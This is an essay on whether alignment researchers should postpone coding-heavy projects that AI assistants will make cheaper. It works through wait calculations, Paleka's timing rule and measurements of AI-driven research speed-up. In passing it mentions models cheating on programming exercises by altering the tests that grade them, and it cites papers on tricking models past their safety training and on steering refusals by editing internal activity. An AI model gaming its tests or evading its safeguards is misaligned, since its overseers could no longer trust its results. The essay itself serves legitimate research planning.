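# Should alignment researchers postpone work that AI assistants will soon make cheap?

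## The decision alignment researchers face

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to find out whether a given system does so. They work at AI companies, universities, government institutes and charities. Some look for training methods that remove dishonest or dangerous behaviour. Others build tests that provoke such behaviour, search inside trained models for its causes, or work on theoretical questions, such as what it would mean for a machine to be honest.

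Much of this work is programming, and AI systems now do a good deal of programming. A researcher planning a big project can therefore wait a year or two and then have AI do most of the labour at a fraction of today's cost, an option that hardly existed five years ago. Some alignment researchers think such projects should wait unless there is a clear reason to do them now. Others reply that early work teaches people to judge what AI systems will later produce, that extra labour cannot speed up some kinds of research, and that forecasts of AI progress are too uncertain to plan around.

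The question of when to do alignment work predates capable AI assistants. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote about it in 2014, and people in AI safety returned to it in 2019 and 2023. By January 2025, AI systems could finish programming tasks that take a specialist an hour or two, and the discussion had turned to practical advice about which projects to start. In 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did so in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

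### Implementation and conceptual work

Implementation work means writing code, building datasets and running experiments whose design is already settled. Suppose a team wants to know whether ten language models cheat on programming exercises by altering the tests that grade them, and has written down exactly what counts as cheating. Someone still has to collect the exercises, write the program that runs the models on them, and rerun the experiment after fixing bugs.

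Conceptual work means choosing problems, defining terms, and building arguments or theory that no experiment settles directly. One example is deciding what a model must do to count as deceiving someone rather than just being wrong. Two careful researchers can read the same transcripts and disagree about this, and a larger experiment will not resolve their disagreement.

Most projects involve both planning and engineering, in unequal amounts. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, interviewed AI researchers before 2025. The researchers' descriptions suggested that forming hypotheses and planning are vital but take relatively little of a project's time. Their predictions differed greatly, but they all expected engineering tasks to be the main driver of automation over the following five years.

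### What AI assistants do in late 2026

An AI assistant is an AI system that does parts of research under a person's direction. In late 2026, most assistants in research teams are coding agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. They write code, launch experiments, monitor training runs and find faults, and a researcher often runs several at once. OpenAI compares its own system to a research intern, which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Agents seldom do high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In a follow-up with data to October, also titled *Research acceleration*,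 OpenAI estimated that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Anthropic's figures look similar. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that the company rated Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development in August. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic did not find Claude operating fully autonomously in any area it measured.

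Both companies were describing themselves, and their figures cover AI research in general, so they apply to alignment teams only by analogy. The one outside check comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. It investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that much of the company's acceleration came from people using models as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so readers cannot examine most of the grounds for that conclusion.

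Unlike an assistant, an automated researcher would carry a project from question to result with little human help. OpenAI hopes to have one by March 2028. The modest case for waiting requires only better assistants, while the ambitious case requires automated researchers. Waiting for automated researchers could bring far larger savings, but their arrival date is much less certain.

### Postponing, abandoning and delegating

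Researchers who postpone a project work on something else for now but, unlike those who abandon it, plan for it to be taken up later. Such planning can take little effort. The online post *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* advises writing a proposal for a project that would need six months to a year of heavy engineering, then turning to directions that are tractable now. The proposal has to be detailed because agents are to carry it out later.

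Researchers can already delegate implementation work to AI assistants, accept their error rate, and spend their own time checking the results. If agents fail at about half of the tasks that take a person an afternoon, a project of many months will need a lot of checking. Still, much research is now done this way, so anyone deciding whether to wait should compare waiting with starting now using the assistants of late 2026. Comparing it with writing every line themselves would make waiting look better than it is.

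### A study of twelve months

One example will serve for the arithmetic throughout. It comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model: which internal patterns stand for which concepts, and which of them produce a given behaviour. A team wants to detect, from a language model's internal activity alone, when the model gives an answer that conflicts with information it has stored. The study would cost 12 researcher-months with today's assistants. (A researcher-month is one person working for one month.)

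Implementation takes 60% of this time, or 7.2 months. The team must assemble thousands of questions, record the model's internal activity on each, train small detectors on the recordings, and repeat the procedure on several models. The other 40%, or 4.8 months, goes into choosing definitions and judging results. The team must decide how to distinguish a fact the model has stored from a phrase it has absorbed because people often repeat it. When a detector scores well, the team must also determine whether it is detecting the conflict or just the odd wording of the questions that produce one.

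The split limits how much time faster implementation can save. If implementation took a sixth as long, it would take 1.2 months and the whole study 6. If it took no time, 4.8 months would remain, and only assistants that were also good at definitions and judgement could shorten the study further. These proportions are invented for illustration. Judging by Epoch AI's interviews, many projects spend a smaller share of their time on planning than this one, so faster implementation could save a larger share of theirs.

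### Three people who could decide

A researcher choosing her next project, a funder dividing a budget and a student choosing a career may all consider this study. They can reach different answers without any of them being wrong.

The researcher compares the study with the other items on her list. If she chooses wrong, she loses some months, and she can reconsider whenever a better model comes out.

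A funder, or the field as a whole, can pay one team to run a study now and leave several similar ones for later. It also has to worry, as an individual researcher hardly does, that if everyone sensibly postpones the same kind of work, nobody will gain experience in it. Funders choose among kinds of research, so it matters to them which kinds AI will take over first. David Demitri Africa, writing on his own website, tentatively estimates that AI will automate well-scoped mathematical and theoretical work 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. He infers this from scores on programming and mathematics tests, which is thin evidence, and his estimate does not cover deciding which theorems are worth proving. If he is right, money for theory pays for human labour that will stay scarce a little longer.

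The student has to plan years ahead. A doctorate that starts in 2027 may end in 2031 or 2032, so she has to guess what human researchers will still be doing by then, and she cannot easily change her plans with every new model. But she may have good reason to take on a study that the experienced researcher leaves alone, because it would teach her things the experienced researcher already knows.

### The case for waiting as four premises

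For a single project, the case for waiting comes to this:

1. The work will become much cheaper.
2. Its result loses little by coming late.
3. Doing it now teaches or produces nothing that later work needs.
4. The cheap labour will arrive in time, and someone will use it on this problem.

All four premises are matters of degree. A large saving outweighs a small loss from lateness, and a researcher who somewhat doubts one premise may still be right to wait. But if any premise fails badly enough, the researcher has sufficient reason to start now, or at least not to count on the future.

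How quickly AI reduces the time research takes is an empirical question, and the reduction can be steep for narrow tasks. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), found that people with a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with an older one. Their task was to make a training script run faster, which is implementation work with a clear score. The result provides little evidence about how much newer models would shorten the 4.8 months of definitions and judgement in the interpretability study.

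*Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* describes a case in which a team can wait without delivering its result too late. The case depends on three quantities: the date better research technology arrives, the time the project then takes, and the date somebody will apply the result. If a project started on the first date would finish by the last, starting earlier gains nothing, because the result would go unused until then. Suppose the better tools arrive in January 2028 and cut the interpretability study to 6 researcher-months, so that two people finish it by the end of March. If an AI company is to choose its monitoring methods in June, the team has lost nothing by waiting. If the company chooses in February, the team has missed the decision it wanted to inform, though the same two people could have finished in June 2027 by starting that January. The study would then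 have been timely work, meaning work whose result people need before AI labour becomes abundant, or which loses value if it comes late. The essay acknowledges that nobody knows these dates in practice, and that a result is often useful to different degrees at different times.

The third premise is about what a project produces besides its answer. A team that has trained detectors by hand has seen many that looked right but weren't. This builds evaluation ability, the ability to tell good research from research that only looks good, which the team may need when agents produce fifty detector studies in a week. The project may also produce a dataset or a definition that others build on. An experienced team repeating a familiar method gains much less, so the premise can be true for one team and false for another doing the same project.

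The fourth premise requires AI labour to be available in time and to be useful for this problem. An automation forecast, an estimate of when AI will be able to do a given kind of research, can be too early. Even if the forecast is correct, teams need time to fit new tools into real projects, as *Should we just wait* also warns. Extra workers also do not much shorten serial work, in which the steps must follow one another. If each round of the interpretability study depends on the results of the last, a thousand agents will not finish it a thousand times sooner. Finally, the labour has to be assigned to this problem, and its owners could put it to other uses.

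Where both things go right, they are a reason not to start now. The overtaking probability is the chance that abundant AI labour solves a problem in time, making today's work on it nearly worthless. A reader commented below the essay on postponing that once research becomes easier, other people are more likely to do it anyway, so a researcher who ignores this will overestimate how much difference her early start makes.

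Even if all four premises hold, postponing a project makes sense only if the researcher has something better to do in the meantime. *Should we just wait* roughly estimates that it is often better to complete ten small projects in six months and then one big project in two more than to spend seven months on the big one alone. The big result arrives a month later, but the researcher also has ten others. This estimate is a guess, and it requires the time needed for the big project to fall by more than 70% within half a year, from seven months to two. The ten small projects must also be worth doing now by the same standard, because assistants will speed up many of them as well. A researcher whose other ideas require just as much coding and can wait just as easily gains little by switching to them.

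## The case for waiting

The arithmetic behind the case for waiting comes from space travel. A crew travelling to another star can't upgrade its ship on the way, so a faster ship that leaves decades later may overtake it. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, described a "wait calculation" to work out whether starting later with better technology beats starting now. His example was a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, begins its account of his paper with a ship that flies at 150 kilometres per second and takes 12,000 years to get there. If the speed engineers can reach doubles every hundred years, a crew that waits 690 years makes the trip in 100 and arrives 790 years from now.

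That crew would arrive slightly sooner if it left earlier. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's best departure date as about 635 years from now. A crew leaving then would travel for 145 years and arrive about 780 years from now. Crews that left before or after that date would arrive later.

The best departure date depends heavily on how fast the technology improves. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) found that record speeds doubled about every 15 years from a steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe. At that rate, a crew whose journey would take 100 years at current speeds should wait 33 years and would arrive 55 years from now. If the journey would take less than about 22 years, the crew should leave at once. (Heller gives Kennedy's total as 712 years rather than 780.)

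Astronomers at the University of Arizona had made the same calculation for computers in 1999. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, assumes that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months, and that a team runs its whole calculation on one machine. If the calculation would take less than 26 months on today's machine, the team finishes earliest by starting now. If it would take 41.2 months, the team can wait a year, buy a better machine, compute for 26 months and still finish 3.25 months sooner than if it had started immediately. The paper is partly a joke, but other astronomers took the rule seriously. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on what stars' vibrations reveal about their interiors, cites the 26-month limit when it discusses the next generation of computers.

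### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that speed doubles every year and that a project keeps the speed it had at the start. A job that would take W years now takes W·2^(−s) years if it begins s years from now. It therefore ends at

s + W·2^(−s).

For a job of four years, the finishing dates are as follows.

| Years of waiting | Length of the job by then | Finish, in years from now |
|---|---|---|
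| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 2.91 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3.50 |

Extra waiting changes the finishing date at a rate of 1 − W·ln 2·2^(−s). The 1 is there because each day of waiting delays the start by a day, and the other term is how much shorter the job becomes in that day. At s = 0, the saving exceeds the delay only if W is greater than 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 years, so waiting helps only with jobs longer than that. Such a job finishes earliest if it starts when it has shrunk to 1.44 years. A four-year job reaches that length after 1.47 years of waiting and finishes 2.91 years from now.

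The 26-month and 22-year thresholds come from the same calculation for other rates of improvement, which divides 18 months and 15 years by ln 2.

The interpretability study would take one person 12 months with today's assistants, which is below the threshold of a little over 17 months. Even if every part of the study became twice as fast each year and the researcher could never change her tools after starting, she would finish earliest by starting now. The wait calculation in its original form therefore gives her no reason to postpone the study.

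### Changing tools midway

The comparison with starships is also weakened by the fact that researchers can change their tools partway through a project. The calculation assumes, as Kennedy (2013) states, that voyagers' technology stays the same after they leave. But a researcher who begins a study in January and gets a better coding agent in June can start using it right away. On any given date, she works as fast as the tools of that date allow, regardless of when she began.

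If her speed at time t is 2^t, then between a start at s and a finish at T she completes (2^T − 2^s)/ln 2 years' worth of work, measured at today's speed. Setting this equal to W gives the finishing date:

T = log₂(2^s + W·ln 2).

T grows with s, so a later start always means a later finish. If she starts the four-year job now, she finishes 1.92 years from now, almost a year before the earliest date someone who cannot change tools could finish. If she waits a year and a half to start, she finishes 2.49 years from now.

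Waiting saves the researcher labour. The project takes her 1.92 years of work if she starts now, but only 0.99 if she starts in a year and a half. By waiting, she finishes about seven months later and does eleven months less work. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what she does while she waits.

### Which project to do first

The remaining argument for waiting is about the order of projects. Suppose a researcher plans to do two projects, one after the other, and each would take a year at today's speed. One is all implementation, which AI makes twice as fast every year. The other is all conceptual work, which AI does not speed up.

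If she does the conceptual project first, it takes a year. By then her tools are twice as fast and still improving, so the implementation project takes another 0.43 years. If she reverses the order, the implementation project takes 0.76 years, and the conceptual project then takes another year.

| Order | Conceptual result | Implementation result | Both finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual first | 1.00 years | 1.43 years | 1.43 years |
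| Implementation first | 1.76 years | 0.76 years | 1.76 years |

She saves four months by doing the conceptual project first and postponing the coding until her tools are better, without being idle in the meantime.

Waiting delays the implementation result by eight months, from 0.76 years to 1.43. If an AI company is going to choose its monitoring methods at the end of the first year, the result will come too late to inform that choice. But the conceptual result arrives nine months earlier, so if a month's delay is equally harmful for either result, the conceptual project should come first. Once a month's delay is about 13% more harmful for the implementation result than for the conceptual one, doing the implementation first reduces the total harm from delay. Waiting is then better only if the benefit of the four months saved outweighs the extra harm.

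The gain comes from the difference between the two projects, because two year-long implementation projects would take 1.25 years together in either order.

The gain within a single project is also limited. One person would finish the interpretability study in about 9.5 months if all the conceptual work could come first, compared with about 10.8 months if it all came last. But some of that work is judging the detector's results, which can't be done until the detector exists, so settling the definitions first would save less than the full five or six weeks.

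Betting that technology will improve is fairly safe for a researcher who reorders her projects, but not for one who idles. *Simulations* (2012), which makes the same wait calculation for computer simulations in physics, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If AI tools stopped improving tomorrow, the researcher with two projects would need two years in either order, and her only loss would be getting the implementation result a year later. Someone who waited a year and a half before starting a four-year job would finish after five and a half years instead of four.

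### Saving money and saving hours

Researchers can save money for later but not working hours, and much of an online argument in 2019 depended on this difference. It began with the economist Robin Hanson, who had written that the main reason for society to worry about AI risk already was "foom", a scenario in which one AI system suddenly outgrows all the others and takes over the world. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, listed further reasons in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. One was that building a system with the right values may cost so much extra that aligned systems could not catch up with unaligned ones that were built first.

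Hanson replied in the comments that people should be strongly tempted to wait when they can expect some warning, because they will know more later and have better tools, and the resources they save today will have grown. In his view, solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it, so a large effort at the right moment can replace years of early work. He still favored having a few people work on AI risk, to track the problem and tell everyone else when it came closer.

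Dai objected that alignment work was shorter of talent than of funding, and that saving talent for later does not make it grow. Hanson answered that there is nothing to debate unless people have some influence over how something is allocated, whether they call it resources or talent. Dai replied that researchers cannot increase the number of alignment researchers later by not working on alignment today. Funders can invest money and spend it later, but he expected plenty of funding by the time the warning signs were clear. He thought extra money would do little good then, because turning it into qualified researchers would be as hard as in 2019. He allowed that the money or talent might still do more good in another cause now.

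Other commenters doubted that resources can replace time, and one said that fifty Einsteins would not have invented general relativity fifty times as fast. Hanson kept his view, and in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that money invested now gives people far more to spend on analysis later. He added that people usually learned to control past technologies by knowing in detail how they worked.

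AI assistants have changed this argument in different ways for the two kinds of resource. Hanson expected a long wait, and over decades investments can multiply. He called a 15% chance of human labour being obsolete within ten years a "crazy extreme" prediction. Over one or two years, interest is trivial compared with the fall in the price of research labour. At 5% a year, a grant of $100,000 becomes about $110,000 in two years. If a researcher-month of coding then achieves four times as much, at the same salary and with little spent on AI, the grant buys about 4.4 times as much implementation work as it does today, but only about 1.1 times as much conceptual work if AI does not speed that up.

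So Dai's answer is weaker for funders than it was in 2019, at least for projects that are mostly programming, because they no longer have to find and train a person for each extra month of coding. His answer to researchers still holds, since they can't save this year's hours for later and can only choose which project to use them on.

### Paleka's rule

In January 2025 the AI safety researcher Daniel Paleka resolved not to work on a bigger project without a clear reason to do it now. Each new generation of models had saved him more time on coding, while progress on softer skills, such as coming up with ideas, seemed slower to him.

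To apply the rule, he suggests assuming that total coding time halves every year. Before starting any significant technical work, a researcher should write a short description of what she wants to achieve and explain why it needs doing this year rather than in two years, when it would take 25% of the engineering time. Some work is easy to justify, such as finding a security flaw before attackers do.

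The halving is a working assumption, and it applies only to engineering. For the interpretability study, waiting two years would reduce implementation from 7.2 months to 1.8, but the 4.8 months of definitions and judgement would remain. The study would therefore take 6.6 researcher-months instead of 12. That saving of 5.4 months is large, but the whole study would not shrink to three months, because only implementation falls to 25% of its original length.

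Paleka borrows the starship comparison and adds an example from AI that fits it well. A multi-year training run begun in 2022 would not have produced a better model than a much shorter run in 2024, because a run is hard to change once it has started. He concedes that his own research is different, because it gives results quickly and, if language models can rewrite old code, he can soon change the tools he chose early on. He still thinks some projects make no sense to start now if they can be done later.

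### Five papers from 2024

Paleka then went through the papers he contributed to in 2024 and asked whether that had been the right time to do each one.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* described a security weakness in commercial models. One co-author thought the timing was right, because researchers should publish a vulnerability immediately unless they have a good reason not to. He thought the paper also improved the policy debate on model security somewhat. But his own part was mostly roughly ten pages of mathematics and tinkering with algorithms. He thought that if the next models were as good as promised, he could have done a follow-up of that kind in days in 2025.

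In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, he wrote about ways to trick a model into ignoring its safety training or instructions. Other researchers use the paper mainly as a reference. Publishing such work early has advantages and drawbacks, but he felt this paper came at the right time. He was also satisfied with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which popularised a way to make open models refuse more or fewer requests by changing their internal activity. Later work built on it, including a paper from Meta on making models harder to trick.

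He was less happy with a paper on a 2024 competition in which some teams defended language models and others attacked them. Most of the work went into building the competition platform. The results depended heavily on models that were out of date within a year, and he thought a team in 2026 could do the same study far more efficiently and get more relevant results.

The last paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, covered how to evaluate a model's predictions before the right answers are known. He still liked its ideas. But AI forecasters were not yet good enough for the benchmark to have much immediate use, and he had spent a lot of time on engineering that 2025 tools could have drastically shortened. A quick 15-page paper might have been more efficient than the 56 pages he and his colleagues wrote.

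He concluded that half of the papers were mistimed, although he clearly faulted only two of the five when judging them individually. Both involved a lot of engineering, as we would expect from the argument about order.

The audit is weak evidence for the rule. One person graded only his own share of the work. By then he knew which papers other people had taken up, which he could not have known when he chose them. Someone applying his rule strictly might have told him to wait when he started on the refusal paper. His verdict on the two papers he faults also depends on tools that he expected but had not yet used.

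A paper is mistimed only if Paleka could have done something better with the months it took, and he does not name the projects he would have done instead. He would not have postponed the forecasting paper, but would have published its ideas immediately in a shorter form and left out much of the engineering. Researchers can easily overlook this option if they ask only whether to do the work now or later.

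He acknowledges two things that the audit leaves out. First, the work made him a stronger researcher, and he doubts that he could have gained the experience without doing some of it himself. That counts in favour of papers he marks as mistimed. Second, another group independently did much of the work on stealing models and published it a week later, and several teams were working on ideas close to the refusal paper. The field might have had those results almost as soon without him, so two of his well-timed papers may have mattered less than their reception suggests.

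### Whether waiting ever ends

The competition paper also raises a difficulty for the rule. A study of 2026 models would be more relevant than one of 2024 models, but a study of 2028 models would be more relevant still. Coding will also take less work each year as long as tools keep improving. A researcher who accepts this reasoning once seems bound to accept it every year and never start the project.

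Space researchers met the same objection. Millis's *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) discusses the "incessant obsolescence postulate", the idea that newer technology will overtake any interstellar mission, which discourages people from launching one. Millis found several conditions under which the postulate stops mattering. Kennedy calculated that a crew should eventually leave, because ships that depart after the best date arrive later. Gottbrath and colleagues found that short calculations should always start at once, so the argument for waiting does not delay all work.

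These answers assume that technology stays fixed after the start, but research similarly reaches a point where further waiting is not worth it. If coding time halves each year, postponing the interpretability study by one year saves 3.6 months of implementation. A second year saves 1.8 months and a third saves 0.9. The loss from having the result later does not shrink in the same way. If the researcher thinks each year without the result is as bad as losing one month of her work, the first two years of waiting are worth it and the third is not. After two years, 4.8 of the remaining 6.6 months are conceptual work, which waiting does not shorten.

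Paleka's rule needs this comparison to work. Under his assumption, a project will take "25% of the engineering time in two years" whether the researcher is deciding in 2025, 2027 or 2029, so a rule based on the percentage alone would postpone it forever. Paleka avoids this by applying the rule only to bigger projects. Once a study has shrunk to two weeks of coding, it is no longer a big project, and the researcher can do it.

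If AI assistants cut the labour of a coding project to a tenth, it becomes a better use of the researcher's next free month and rises on her list. This counters the risk that new conceptual projects could keep pushing it down. If the result would be just as valuable however late it came, she should ask whether anyone needs it, because she may have abandoned the project without admitting it.

A reader of Centauri Dreams had a different worry, that if everyone had waited for cheaper computers, nobody would have bought the machines whose sales paid for better ones. In 1982 he spent a year running a computation on a $100,000 machine, and a $400 home computer could later have done it in less than two hours. For alignment research, his objection is weak as far as the tools are concerned, because alignment teams are a small part of the market for coding agents, and the agents will improve whether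 or not those teams postpone a few studies. But he also said that he would have learned nothing in 1982 if he had not written and tested the code. Researchers who wait lose that learning, however fast the tools improve.

A reader of Paleka's post raised another objection, asking whether the post was really an argument for speeding up AI. A starship's crew should work on better engines until the best launch date, and the equivalent for researchers waiting for AI seems to be working on better AI. But in the starship example only arriving early matters, and faster engines don't bring any deadline closer. Faster AI progress makes alignment research easier but leaves less time before its results are needed. A researcher can accept the whole argument about the order of work, do her conceptual work first, and still have no reason to want the tools sooner.

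## How much cheaper AI assistants have made alignment work

Paleka assumed in January 2025 that coding time would halve every year. If he was right, a coding task in November 2026 takes about 28% of the time it took 22 months earlier. Timing the same alignment study with the tools of both dates would test this directly, but the measurements discussed here cover software developers working on their own projects, people's opinions of their own speed, and the rate at which one AI company's models improve.

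### Trials with software developers

At the start of this period, AI tools could make skilled programmers slower. In a randomised trial by METR, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on mature open-source projects that they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use it, mostly working in Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the trial's abstract.

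The developers didn't notice the slowdown. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developer thought it had taken 80. Economists and machine-learning experts were even further off, predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38%.

Paleka could still be right that AI was already saving him time. The developers in the trial knew their code very well, and METR considered the projects' size and quality standards as possible reasons for the slowdown. An alignment researcher may write a few hundred lines for one experiment and never touch them again, so AI could help her more. But the trial is a reason to be cautious about people's own estimates of how much faster AI makes them.

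METR then began a larger trial. By its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), around 40 developers had completed about 300 tasks. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that newer models do seem to speed developers up materially, but it could not tell by how much, because some developers declined to participate or kept some of their work out of the study. If they kept out the tasks on which AI helps them most, the study would underestimate the gain. In a post quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It is now changing the study's design.

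AI probably used to slow such developers down and now speeds them up, but the trials do not give a rate to compare with Paleka's.

### What people report about their own speed

In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools. Participants reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR had expected this difference. Speed and value can differ because someone who writes three times as many scripts does not necessarily learn three times as much.

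Looking back, the participants judged that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected their work to be 2.5 times as valuable with AI as without it by March 2027. That is a rise of 54% in the first year and 25% in the second. Coding speed could still have doubled in the first year, because coding is only part of most people's jobs. But a researcher who plans on getting twice as much done each year is more optimistic than these participants.

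The survey's participants may also have overestimated their speed-up, as the developers in the trial did. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remembered the earlier findings. In the trial, tasks took about 1.5 times as long as the developers believed. If the survey's participants made the same error, the threefold speed-up they reported was actually twofold. Under Paleka's assumption, the speed-up would be 2.2-fold by March 2026, provided the tools of January 2025 saved almost no time. The two numbers are close, but this calculation applies one group's error to another group's answers, so it shows only that his assumption is plausible.

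Anthropic's staff reported the largest productivity gains. Those who used the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a few months before. METR collected these answers from informal Slack polls and considered them very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that staff put little effort into answering, and that a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

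METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which cited the survey. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and again pointed out how hard it is to get calibrated answers of this kind.

Counting code doesn't depend on people's opinions, but it can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The count would rise eightfold, for example, if an agent wrote 400 lines for a task that a person would have done in 50.

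### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR judged Anthropic's research mainly by how much the company's models improved. It measured that improvement chiefly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

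Since October 2025, this number has grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other developers' models. The index may also exaggerate the real improvement because it consists of tasks whose results are easy to verify, and progress in the years used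 for comparison may have been unusually slow.

The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's graph in several ways. The points also fit a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. On that reading, progress still accelerated, but by less, and part of the past year's gain came from a jump that may not happen again.

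It is harder to establish how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, did not cause it. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

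Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

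Even with nothing redacted, an alignment team could not use the study to work out what its next project will cost. METR measured how quickly a company's models improve at tasks with clear answers, which depends on ideas, data and computing power as well as labour. The people doing the work also had help from unreleased models, which a university group does not have. Costs might fall faster than Anthropic's pace of progress has risen for an alignment team whose work is nearly all programming, but hardly change for a team that is stuck on a definition.

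Researchers can reasonably plan on coding time halving every year, though that rate is not established. A cautious researcher would also ask whether she would still postpone the project if coding time halved only every two years.

### From cheaper code to cheaper studies

A short formula gives the effect of cheaper coding on the cost of a whole project. Let f be the share of a project's labour that goes into implementation, and let r be the fraction of today's implementation time that it will take later. If the rest of the work takes as long as before, the project will cost

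1 − f + f·r

of what it costs today. The first part, 1 − f, is the work that AI does not speed up. The second, f·r, is what remains of the implementation.

For the interpretability study, f is 0.6. If coding time halves in each of the next two years, r is 0.25, and the study takes 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 of the original researcher time, which is the 6.6 researcher-months calculated earlier. If coding time halves only once in those two years, the study takes 8.4 researcher-months.

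The share of implementation often matters more than the speed of the tools. Here is what a 12-month study would cost for three different shares, in researcher-months:

| Share of implementation | Coding takes half as long | Coding takes a quarter as long | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.2 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| 60% | 8.4 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

A study that is 90% implementation takes as long after implementation time halves once as the interpretability study does after it halves twice. A study that is 30% implementation still takes 8.4 months even if AI writes all the code instantly. The saving can't exceed the share of the project spent on implementation, so a coding agent can cut a project to a quarter of its original time only if implementation makes up at least three quarters of it. Before consulting any forecast, a researcher can get a better estimate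 of her saving by looking at how she spent her time on her last two or three projects.

The formula also shows why past savings can be a poor guide to future savings. If coding time really has halved every year since January 2025, the 7.2 months of implementation in the interpretability study would have taken about 25.7 months then, and the whole study about 30.5. The total time would therefore have fallen by 61% in 22 months, from 30.5 months to 12. If tools keep improving at the same rate, it will fall by 43% over the next 22 months, to 6.8 months, and by 21% over the 22 months after that, to 5.4. The savings shrink because implementation falls from 84% of the work at the beginning to about 11% at the end. A researcher who expects to gain as much by waiting in 2027 as she did in 2025 will therefore expect too much, even if she is right about how fast the tools improve.

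Something similar may explain how Anthropic's staff can feel 12 times as productive while the company's models improve only about twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Exaggerated answers from staff would explain the difference just as well, and both explanations may be partly true.

### Checking and computing

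In the formula, r has to include all the human time that implementation still takes, such as writing instructions for an agent and checking whether it followed them. If an agent takes twenty minutes to write code that records a model's internal activity, but the researcher needs two days to discover that it recorded the wrong layer, those two days count as implementation.

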